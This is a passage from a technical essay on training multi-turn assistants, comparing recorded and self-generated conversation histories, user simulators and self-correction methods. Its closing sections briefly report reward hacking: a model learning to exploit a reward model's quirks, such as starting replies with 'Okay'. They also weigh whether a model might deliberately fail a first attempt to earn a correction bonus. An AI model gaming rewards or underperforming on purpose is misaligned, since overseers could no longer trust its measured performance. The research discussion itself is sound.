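$$\delta_h=\mathbb{E}_{(s_h,y_h)}\big\|T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h)-T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h)\big\|_1$$

where the average is over the histories and replies that occur when $\pi$ talks to real users. The double bars stand for the same distance between probabilities as in the first theorem, which runs from 0 to 2. If $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the expected total rewards with the two kinds of user, then

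$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\delta_h$$

The proof is the earlier one for a change of assistant with the roles reversed. Let $\Gamma_h$ be the distance between the histories that real and simulated users produce by turn $h$. It starts at zero, and only the user's next message can increase it:

$$\Gamma_{h+1}\le\Gamma_h+\delta_h$$

An unrealistic message from the simulated user at the start of a lesson stays in the history and can affect every later turn. If each turn has the same small error, the bound grows with the square of the number of turns. A full rollout removes the mismatch in the assistant's turns but introduces one in the simulated user's turns that can accumulate just as fast.

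Like the first theorem's bound, this one is too loose to show how much damage a particular simulator does. If the difference in politeness from *Lost in Simulation*, 19.3 percentage points, also held after identical histories, politeness alone would make $\delta_h$ at least 0.386. Over ten turns the bound would then be about $21R_{\max}$, although the two totals can't differ by more than $20R_{\max}$. The difference in politeness may also do little harm, since a tutor can teach a polite student well.

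The theorem also applies to one policy at a time, and $\delta_h$ depends on the policy. In the made-up example, the simulator was accurate for the tutor before training but not afterwards. Checking a simulator against people before training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still be accurate at the end.

Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the user model learned from real messages and the other with a prompted model that took over as the user after a real opening message. When both assistants talked to the learned user, the second fell further behind in longer conversations. When both talked to the prompted user, the gap stayed about the same as conversations got longer.

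### An experiment with two simulators

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas by training Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on two tasks. In MATH-Chat, the assistant helps a student with a hard maths problem and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. In the editing task, the user gives vague instructions for a document, and the reward is the BLEU overlap between the finished document and a target text. Three versions of the assistant learned with GRPO, from different conversations:

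- **Fixed histories:** logs of conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user.
- **Prompted simulator:** new conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, which had only instructions to play the user.
- **Fine-tuned simulator:** new conversations with the same 7B model after it had learned to imitate the user's messages in 1,860 maths and 16,028 editing conversations.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version with CollabLLM's offline method. They tested each version on 200 problems per task and repeated the experiments three times. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

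| Training | MATH-Chat accuracy (%) | Editing BLEU | Editing length (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 |
| CollabLLM, offline | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2.38 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 |
| **Prompted simulator** | **89.3 ± 3.4** | **26.1 ± 1.2** | **4.00** |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 |

Training with the prompted simulator made the model worse at editing than no training at all. The drop of 6.1 points is far larger than the spread between runs, and the model also wrote much more. These editing results contradict the paper's conclusion that interactive training consistently beats fixed histories. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the prompted user, who could see the target text, was too easily satisfied or gave too much away, which left the model unprepared for a more demanding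 user.

The same simulator seems to have helped in maths. Suh and colleagues found a similar split between tasks when they compared assistants trained with prompted and learned users. The learned user's advantage was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but it was not statistically significant in maths or coding. Understanding what the user wants matters less when a problem has one right answer.

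The fine-tuned simulator's results are less impressive than they look because two of its leads are within the reported spread: 0.8 points over fixed histories in editing and 2.2 points over the prompted simulator in maths. Its 6.5-point lead over fixed histories in maths is clearer, but it is based on only three runs.

A bigger problem is that the experiment involved no people. The "human" conversations used to fine-tune the simulator came from Qwen3-235B talking to the untrained Gemma model. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test, so the fine-tuned simulator had learned to imitate the test user. On Zhou and colleagues' index, prompted Qwen3-235B scored 71.1 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, so Qwen3-235B may have been hardly more humanlike than the model it was supposed to improve. The experiment supports training an assistant with a user like the one it will meet, but it can't show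 whether this makes the assistant better with people.

This also changes how to read the fixed-history results. Those histories contained messages from the same model that would play the user in the test, while the prompted simulator's conversations contained the current assistant and a different user. The experiment therefore compares a mismatch in the assistant's turns with one in the user's turns. The user mismatch mattered more in editing but apparently less in maths.

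The maths score doesn't measure teaching either. The assistant is supposed to guide a student step by step, but the reward depends only on the assistant's answer. Wang and colleagues examined 29 problems that the trained model solved and the untrained one didn't, and attributed 62% of the improvements to solving the problem more directly. In one example, the trained model worked out the whole answer in its first reply instead of guiding the student, who then left.

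### User models trained on real conversations

A simulator can learn from people instead. Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of 343,951 real chatbot conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, without the details. UserLM-8b then learned to use that summary and the conversation so far to write the user's next message or end the conversation. In the test where the assistant asks for the answer, UserLM-8b stayed in its role as the user 94% of the time. It was also far better than GPT-4o at predicting when a real user would stop.

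On a set of maths and coding tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as more realistic, which is plausible, but they don't report the assistant's score with human users. A simulator could also lower the score by confusing the assistant in ways that people don't.

That seems to have happened in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index, below many prompted models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame its limited ability to follow complicated role instructions. Its training data, which came from general chatbot use, may also have included few examples of people trying to change a flight.

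Suh and colleagues ran the best test because they measured whether a better user simulator produces an assistant that people prefer. They trained several copies of the same assistant, changing only the simulator. The table shows how often each copy beat the untrained assistant. Language models judged the results on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests.

| User during training | WildBench | 283 people |
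|---|---|---|
| Prompted throughout | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted after a real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Prompted with a random personality | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The 283 people each received one of three writing tasks at random, chose a topic for it from a list, and talked to two assistants at once for at least five turns. After each turn they picked the reply they preferred, and both assistants continued from it. Training with the fine-tuned user helped, but training with a prompted user brought no detectable benefit (50.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%). Because they shared a history, each assistant worked partly from replies the other had written, so the study doesn't show exactly how either would do on its own.

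A larger user simulator improved the assistant only if the simulator had been fine-tuned on data from people. Increasing the size of a fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Using a larger model that was only prompted to act as a user brought no significant gain, possibly because a stronger assistant model writes more fluently but not more like a user.

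More recent work trains the simulator to be difficult in realistic ways. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) started with human conversations, added people's own reports of what they had been thinking, and then rewarded the simulator for 13 kinds of behaviour, such as changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. Assistants trained with the resulting 9-billion-parameter simulated user averaged 29.54 across eight environments, compared with 26.10 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage appeared with all nine test simulators, none of which had been used in training, but the evaluation again included no human users.

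Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeds in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when leading commercial models play the user, compared with 63.6% when the users are people. Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6% for an assistant based on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, some of the difference may come from GPT-5.5 being a better assistant.

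A trained user model also has exposure bias. It learns to continue recorded conversations in which a person wrote the earlier user messages and an older assistant wrote the replies. During assistant training, it must continue from its own messages and respond to an assistant that keeps changing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may fail when the assistant leads the conversation into situations the recordings don't cover.

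*TRACER* (2026) applies the familiar remedy to the simulator, training it on histories that its own messages helped create. After learning from real dialogues, the user model holds whole conversations with a fixed assistant and is rewarded for following a course similar to the one the real user took. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards messages that a judge can't tell apart from the real user's, even when the wording is different, because a recorded message is only one of many things a user could have said.

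### Using people instead of a simulator

Replacing the simulator with real users would remove its error, but current methods need so many conversations that they would be hard to run with them. Each of the ten training steps in Wang and colleagues' maths experiment needed 8,192 conversations, 32 for each of 256 problems. Zhou and colleagues' study, which is large for research with people, collected three conversations for each of its 165 tasks.

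GRPO also needs many conversations from the same opening message, and REFUEL needs two different continuations of the same history. A simulator can restart from turn 2 with no memory of the first continuation, whereas a real student would remember the explanation they had already heard. Developers could use different students for the different continuations, but differences between the students would add noise to the comparison.

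Suh and colleagues give two further reasons for simulation: limited access to users and the risk of letting undertrained models talk to them. Even researchers who have real users may avoid experimenting on them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a coaching system with ratings from real users, but builds a simulator to study how the system should explore and adapt to a new user.

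Simulators may be good enough for testing in some settings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) treats conversations with people as the gold standard and argues that simulators can be an effective, cheaper substitute. Training demands more of a simulator because it changes the assistant in whatever way the simulator rewards.

Suh et al. and Zhou et al. used people to test assistants or simulators, so their results don't show how much an assistant would gain from training on live conversations. I expect that gain to depend partly on how quickly developers could use the conversations, because once training has changed the assistant, they become recorded histories from an older version of the model.

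## Experiments comparing recorded and self-generated histories

Only experiments can show whether training on recorded histories does more harm than training with an imperfect simulated user. A clean test would train the same model twice, on the same turns and with the same users, changing only who wrote the assistant's earlier messages. Gao and colleagues came close to such a test when they evaluated REFUEL.

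### REFUEL and its simpler relatives

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on opening messages from UltraInteract, a dataset with many reasoning problems. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the user. Its prompt included the dialogue so far and the line "What question would you ask next?"

For the test, each trained model held 500 five-turn conversations with the same simulated user. GPT-4 compared each conversation with the untrained model's conversation from the same opening and chose the better one at each length from one to five turns. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

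Gao and colleagues ran most of the set-ups with three training losses. Besides DPO, they used RLOO, which compares each sampled reply with another reply to the same history, and REBEL, the single-reply method from which they developed REFUEL. The table gives win rates averaged over the five turns. The two REFUEL figures are for its first and second rounds.

| Label in the paper | Earlier assistant turns | Replies trained | RLOO | DPO | REBEL loss |
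|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-OFFLINE | recorded | last, written by others | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| LT-MIXED | recorded | last, written by the model | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| LT-ONLINE | current model | last, written by the model | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| MT-MIXED | recorded | any, written by the model | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | current model | any, written by the model | – | – | 56.3, 56.6 |

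Moving from LT-MIXED to LT-ONLINE changes only the roll-in, and it raised the win rate by 3.7 points with RLOO, 2.0 with DPO and 2.7 with REBEL. The DPO runs also used different values of β, so that comparison isolates the effect of the roll-in slightly less well. Among the methods that train any turn, moving from recorded to self-generated histories raised the win rate by 2.1 points in REFUEL's first round.

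Scoring early replies by how the conversation ends helped about as much. With recorded histories throughout, training any turn instead of only the last added 5.9 points with RLOO, 1.1 with DPO and 2.7 with REBEL. Under RLOO, training any turn on recorded histories scored 50.2, compared with 48.0 for training only the last turn on the model's own histories. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that methods using self-generated histories consistently outperform the others.

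Who wrote the reply being trained on can matter more than who wrote the history. Replacing recorded final replies with the model's own raised scores by 5.9 points with DPO and 4.8 with REBEL, but lowered them by 2.1 with RLOO. These differences are rough because the recorded replies came from a larger dataset with more single-turn conversations.

### The pattern over five turns

Win rates change greatly over a conversation, which the averages don't show. These are the win rates for the REBEL loss and, for comparison, the 70-billion-parameter model, which received no extra training.

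| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history, last turn | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Own history, last turn | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Recorded history, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

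Last-turn training on recorded histories produced the best opening replies of any 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison, but by the fourth turn its conversations were losing to the untrained model's. REFUEL started lower and improved. When self-generated histories replaced recorded ones in last-turn training, with nothing else changed, performance fell by 2.1 points at the first turn but rose by 2.5, 3.0, 5.2 and 5.5 points at turns two through five, averaged over the three loss functions. This pattern would be expected if the mismatch in histories grows as a conversation goes on.

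However, a falling win rate alone does not show exposure bias. The 70-billion-parameter model had not trained on these recorded conversations, yet its win rate fell by 15 points from the first turn to the last. REFUEL overtook it at the fourth turn, but the larger model still had the higher average over all five turns, at 61.2.

With 500 conversations, the standard error is about 2.2 points for a single win rate and about 3.2 for the difference between two independent rates. Averaging over five turns reduces the error less than averaging five independent samples would, because all five turns come from the same 500 conversations. None of the roll-in effects on the averages is convincing alone. They are all in the same direction, but they share the same test openings and opponent, and the error estimate doesn't include variation between training runs. The 9.4-point gain at turn 5 with REBEL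 is harder to attribute to chance, although it is also the largest of the 15 differences that could have been picked.

### Longer conversations and different users

The recorded and self-generated training conversations differed in length, which affects the whole comparison. According to the appendix, 54% of the recorded conversations in LT-MIXED had one assistant turn and only 3% had five, while the model's own conversations were spread evenly across lengths of one to five turns.

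Last-turn training therefore targeted the fifth reply about six times as often with self-generated histories as with recorded ones, and the opening reply in 20% of cases instead of 54%. For the any-turn methods, opening replies made up roughly 46% of training with REFUEL and 72% with recorded histories.

This probably explains much of the drop in performance at turn one, since an opening reply has no earlier turns whose source could directly affect it. Similarly, part of the gain at turn 5 may come from training on long conversations rather than on self-generated ones. Training on recorded conversations with the same mix of lengths would have separated the two effects.

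Gao and colleagues also report a second average, which weights each turn by the share of training conversations with that length. Here last-turn REBEL training scores 55.6 with recorded histories and 54.2 with self-generated ones, which reverses the order. But the weights for each method come from its own training data, so the two scores weight the opening reply differently. Using the recorded data's proportions for every method gives 55.6 for last-turn training on recorded histories, 54.1 for last-turn training on self-generated ones, 55.9 for any-turn training on recorded ones and 55.5 for REFUEL's second round. If most users leave after a turn or two, as in this dataset, REFUEL's advantage disappears.

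The user messages also differed. LT-ONLINE and REFUEL trained on histories with messages from the same simulator that played the user in the test. The recorded histories contained UltraInteract's own user messages, which can look very different from the simulator's. In one that the paper reproduces, the user responds to a wrong solution with a paragraph that goes through the errors step by step and explains what the assistant should have done, whereas the simulator asks a single question. At test time, a model trained only on the recorded messages had to adapt to a new kind of user as well as continue from its own replies.

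One of the printed examples also raises doubts about what the win rate measures. A user asks for the smallest number of equal square tiles that will pave a room 8 m 47 cm long and 7 m 77 cm wide. The largest tile that fits both sides exactly is 7 cm across, so the answer is 13,431. None of the five models shown finds it. REFUEL's model misreads 7 m 77 cm as 877 cm and uses the resulting area in all five replies. Gao and colleagues present the conversation as an example of conciseness because the model builds on its earlier calculations instead of starting again each time, but here those calculations were wrong. GPT-4 may well prefer such conversations, but that preference is weak evidence of whether the model can recover from its own errors.

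### Scripted questions as a cleaner test

The experiment with scripted users removes both problems. The user's wording and the number of turns stay the same, so LT-MIXED and LT-ONLINE differ only in the assistant's earlier replies. Gao and colleagues ran it on UltraInteract and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), training only the last four layers of the model.

| Training | HH, RLOO | HH, REBEL loss | UltraInteract, RLOO | UltraInteract, REBEL loss |
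|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history, last turn | 74.5 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Own history, last turn | 75.0 | 80.2 | 70.2 | 73.4 |
| Recorded history, any turn | 76.2 | 78.6 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | – | 82.8 | – | 79.6 |

In last-turn training, models trained on their own histories scored higher than models trained on recorded ones, by 0.6 points on HH with REBEL, 0.5 on HH with RLOO, and 3.0 on UltraInteract with either loss. UltraInteract's test set has 500 conversations, so the standard error of a difference is about 2.9 points. The HH test set is larger, with roughly 4,230 conversations, but even if GPT-4 had judged all of them, a difference of 0.6 would be smaller than the standard error.

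These averages dilute the effect because many of the conversations have only one turn (59% in UltraInteract). If the test set has the same mix and the one-turn conversations contributed nothing to the gain, the gain on multi-turn conversations would be about 7 points. The same calculation for HH gives less than 1 point, so dilution can't explain the small effect there.

Because a scripted user never reacts to the model's replies, the result is better read as an estimate of how much a model benefits from training on histories that contain its own replies. The benefit could be larger in an open conversation.

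REFUEL beat last-turn training on self-generated histories by 2.6 points on HH and 6.2 on UltraInteract. In this cleaner experiment, then, training every turn on its long-run result improved scores more than switching from recorded to self-generated histories did. REFUEL also learned more slowly at first, which Gao and colleagues suggest is because it spreads its early training over all the turns.

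On UltraInteract, last-turn REBEL training on recorded histories moved the model almost twice as far from its starting point as training on self-generated ones, with a KL of 121.7 against 62.9. The model trained on recorded histories also got a higher score from the reward model, 0.93 against 0.82, but GPT-4 preferred it less often. The extra movement seems to have raised the reward score rather than the quality of the responses.

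### The collapse to 34%

Any-turn training collapsed on UltraInteract, to 33.3% with RLOO and 34.4% with REBEL. Given the make-up of the dataset, recorded histories are unlikely to explain this collapse, although at face value it is the strongest evidence against them.

For a conversation with a single turn, every method in the table trains on the same kind of example. In longer conversations, an any-turn method that picks the first reply does what REFUEL does there, because no assistant turn precedes that reply. When it picks the last reply, it does the same as last-turn training on recorded histories. Only a reply in the middle, with a recorded history before it and a new continuation after it, gives an example that the other methods don't use. With UltraInteract's mix of lengths, such replies make up less than 7% of the training examples. The rest are of kinds that produced win rates of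 70% and 80% elsewhere in the table.

The average score from the reward model also fell, to about −0.25, while every other method scored between 0.78 and 0.93. Training therefore failed at its own objective, so a poor choice of reward model can't alone explain the result. No similar failure occurred on HH, where long conversations are more common and middle replies therefore matter more.

The appendix lists the training settings but does not explain the drop. Training on UltraInteract may have become unstable because it lacked the penalty that kept the model near its starting point on HH. The two losses ended up within about a point of each other, which might instead suggest a fault in how this method's examples were generated. Either way, the 45-point gap between this method and REFUEL is poor evidence about who should write the earlier turns.

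### Correcting one's own first attempt

A more direct way to measure exposure bias is to take one trained model and change only the history it receives. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using conversations with two assistant turns. The model attempts a maths or coding problem, is told to look for a possible error, and tries again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first attempt was right, so the experiment needs no simulated user.

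One method, Pair-SFT, uses recorded histories. The researchers collected many solutions from the untrained model, paired wrong ones with right ones for the same problem, and trained the model to write the right solution after the wrong one. They then had the trained model correct both a fixed set of first attempts from the untrained model and first attempts it wrote itself.

As training continued, the model became better at correcting the recorded attempts, with a slight improvement even on problems it had not trained on. However, it became substantially worse at correcting its own attempts. The recorded attempts came from the model that training had started from, so even a history generated by an earlier version of a model can be a poor substitute for one generated by the current version. Pair-SFT left first-attempt accuracy in maths almost unchanged, at 52.4% compared with 52.6% before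 training, so the decline can't have much to do with a better model's remaining mistakes being harder to correct.

The coding results quantify a similar contrast. In one test, the model repairs faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. In another, it writes a program and then revises it. The column for its own faulty programs is calculated from the published rates at which answers changed from wrong to right.

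| Training | Repairs PaLM 2's faulty programs | Repairs its own faulty programs | Own accuracy, first → second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 17% | 53.7% → 56.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 10% | 56.1% → 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 32% | 52.4% → 64.6% |

SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method, trains on self-generated first attempts. SCoRe and Pair-SFT performed similarly well when tested on PaLM 2's programs, but on the model's own programs, Pair-SFT was worse than no training.

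The gap between 59.8% and 10% doesn't measure exposure bias, because the columns come from different benchmarks and a model's own failures tend to be on problems it finds hard. The important result is that Pair-SFT improved one kind of repair and not the other. The sample is also small. The second benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so the untrained model repaired 13 of its own programs, Pair-SFT's model repaired 7 and SCoRe's repaired 25.

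### Models that stop changing their answers

Training on self-generated first attempts did not by itself solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the difference between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change.

A model can get a correct second answer by fixing a wrong first one or by being right the first time and leaving the answer alone. Both strategies can earn full reward on training problems. Leaving the answer alone is usually easier to learn, but it doesn't help when the first attempt at a new problem is wrong. Once the model rarely changes its answer, it also produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce.

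Supervised training can collapse in the same way. Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, so that Pair-SFT's model would learn not to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model then scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no problem changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

SCoRe prevents this collapse in two stages:

1. Train the second attempt for accuracy, with a strong KL penalty that keeps *first* attempts close to those of the untrained model. The model can't improve by getting the first answer right, so it has to learn to make useful changes.
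2. Train both attempts for accuracy, and add a bonus to the second attempt's reward for progress between them.

With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

If $\alpha=2$, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, 0 for repeating a wrong one, and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one.

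With the bonus, a wrong first answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2, so a model that gets credit for both attempts might do best by failing the first on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy in maths was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

| Training, tested on 500 maths problems | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
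|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

With SCoRe, the second attempt corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct answers wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the untrained model, though, came from leaving correct answers alone. The untrained model changed 15.8% of all its answers from right to wrong when asked to look for an error, compared with 1.4% for the model trained with SCoRe. The share changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In coding, more of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers.

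Training on single attempts gave the best first answers but made second answers worse. Similarly, Gao and colleagues got their best opening replies from last-turn training on mostly short recorded conversations. Preparing a model for later turns may weaken its first answers partly because less of the training goes to the first turn.

In some experiments with SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues added recorded first attempts from the untrained model during reinforcement learning, and found that this could help substantially when training data was limited. As the model trains, its own first attempts become more alike and more often correct, so the older attempts give it more varied mistakes to practise correcting. This fits Kakade and Langford's argument for starting in situations that the learner now seldom reaches.

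The experiment provides less evidence about how a model handles a user's reaction, because the instruction mentioned a possible error every time and so gave no information about the answer. Kumar and colleagues also trained for only one round of correction, so their results can't show whether the benefit grows over more turns.

### Evidence from other models

In the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, full rollouts beat fixed histories in maths, which agrees with REFUEL's results, but the two simulators gave opposite results in editing. Li and colleagues' survey of multi-turn interaction reports broader benchmark studies in which general RLHF methods often had little effect on multi-turn performance or made it worse. This would be expected if training on single replies transfers poorly to whole conversations. But the models in these studies differ in many ways, so the results can't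 separate the effect of recorded histories from the effect of the lack of credit for early replies.

A more recent experiment found a problem that changing the roll-in didn't fix. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training first on single replies to recorded histories and then on conversations in which a language model plays a patient. Each of these conversations starts from a recorded one, and the model being trained writes up to four more replies. The reward model scores each reply in context, and every reply receives the average score as its reward.

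The model learned to exploit the same weaknesses in the reward model under both kinds of training. One habit was to begin replies with "Okay". Self-generated histories didn't prevent this, even though the reward model's input included earlier replies that began the same way. The set-up doesn't score how the conversation ends, so it doesn't test everything REFUEL does, but it shows that a more realistic history can't make up for a reward model that scores the wrong things highly.

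Model size could raise or lower the benefit of training on self-generated histories. A stronger model makes fewer early mistakes and may already know how to correct them, which would reduce the benefit. But it is also more likely to hold long conversations, where Gao and colleagues found the largest gains. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained one with 4 billion, so neither result may hold for a current frontier model. Kumar and colleagues' test would be the easiest to repeat at that scale, because it needs only one trained model and two sets of first attempts.

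## How models trained each way drift

*Conversation drift* is a change in a model's behaviour during one conversation, while its parameters stay the same. For example, a tutor might teach well at turn 1 and badly at turn 8. *Training drift* is a change in the model over training steps, so that even its opening reply differs from what it would have written before. A reader can see conversation drift in one long transcript, but has to compare two versions of the model to see training drift.

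In theory, a model trained on recorded histories should be prone to conversation drift because it gets no practice at continuing from its own replies. A model trained on its own conversations gets that practice, but its wording may drift away from human language, because it learns from text it wrote itself and a reward for success doesn't keep that text close to human language. The evidence for both predictions is weaker than the theory implies.

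### The loss from splitting a task over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 tasks that normally fit in one message into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the details one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

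The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task. On average, the models scored 39% lower in the split conversations than with the whole task in one message. (A summary figure in the paper gives 35%, but the per-model results support 39%.) Models that received the same pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring favored the split conversations in one respect, since a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempted answer was right.

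Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lower ability and lower reliability. If $S$ is the set of scores from the ten runs on one task, then

$$\text{aptitude}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Suppose a model averages 60% on ten tasks. If it solves six of them every time and never solves the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves every task in six runs out of ten, its average aptitude and unreliability are both 100. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs on the same split task typically differed by about 50 points.

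The models could therefore often still solve the split task, but much less reliably. For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, I would not take this division of the loss as evidence of two separate causes. If the chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every task, nearly all of the loss would show up as unreliability.

Setting GPT-4o's temperature to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the task in one message. When the task was split across messages, unreliability stayed at around 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Models aren't perfectly deterministic at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply changes the history for every later one.

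Another result fits the theory of compounding error less well. Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and finer splitting made little further difference. If a new mistake were equally likely at each turn, performance should have kept falling. The pattern looks more like one big mistake at the start. The models tended to answer before they had the information they needed, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep relying on those answers after the user had supplied the facts.

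Restating the whole task at the end of a split conversation recovered only part of the loss. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when the user listed all the pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation, and 76.6% when the user restated them all after a split conversation. The earlier conversation lowered the score even though the last message contained everything the model needed. This comparison can't separate the effect of the user's scattered messages from the effect of the model's replies to them.

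### Removing the model's earlier replies

Li and colleagues separated the effect of a model's earlier replies from the effect of splitting the task by replacing those replies with "Acknowledged" and keeping the same split tasks and user messages. The experiment also included newer models, which still scored lower on the split versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the one-message and split versions averaged 0.186 across five models, ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Replacing the replies recovered 0.027, about a seventh of the average gap.

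The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because having an early draft of a program helps. Four of the models improved overall, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. Among tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of those results would probably have changed if the model had simply answered again. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of their single-reply replacements three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

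In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They deleted all the model's earlier replies and had it answer again after the same user messages.

| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Maths | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 74.4% | 79.9% |

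The average rose from 47.4% to 63.9%, about halfway to the 79.3% that the model scored when it received each task in one message, though the scoring procedures differed slightly. The programming result comes from only 164 problems, so it is too uncertain to contradict Li and colleagues.

Both experiments show that a model's own earlier text can cause part of the loss, but they don't show where this sensitivity comes from. Neither experiment included a model trained entirely on its own conversations, which might be just as easily misled by its earlier replies.

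### Learning from a cleaned history

Zheng and colleagues' training method, MAIGO, aims to make the model less sensitive to what it wrote earlier. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model that sees a cleaner version of the conversation:

1. The model goes through a split task and writes its own reply to each user message. The user's messages follow a script.
2. For one randomly chosen reply before the last, the copy reads only the user's messages up to that point. It then gives its own probabilities for each successive word of the reply the model wrote.
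3. For the final reply, the copy reads all the user's messages plus the complete task in one piece.
4. Training moves the model's word probabilities, given its real history, towards the copy's.
5. In about a fifth of training steps, the model instead gets the whole task in one message, and training keeps it close to the copy so that it doesn't lose its single-message ability.

For a reply $y_h$ of $n$ words, the loss in the middle of a conversation is

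$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\Big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_h,\,y_{h,<i}),\;\pi(\cdot\mid x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_h,\,y_{h,<i})\Big)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the copy, $y_{h,<i}$ is the part of the reply before word $i$, and $d$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The only difference between the two inputs is that the earlier replies $y_1,\ldots,y_{h-1}$ are missing from the copy's. Replies on which the model and the copy disagree strongly get less weight, because the copy may be a poor guide there. The method needs no reward and no correct answers.

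The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B over the four kinds of task and four training runs per method.

| Training | Task in one message | Task split over turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 79.0% | 55.2% |
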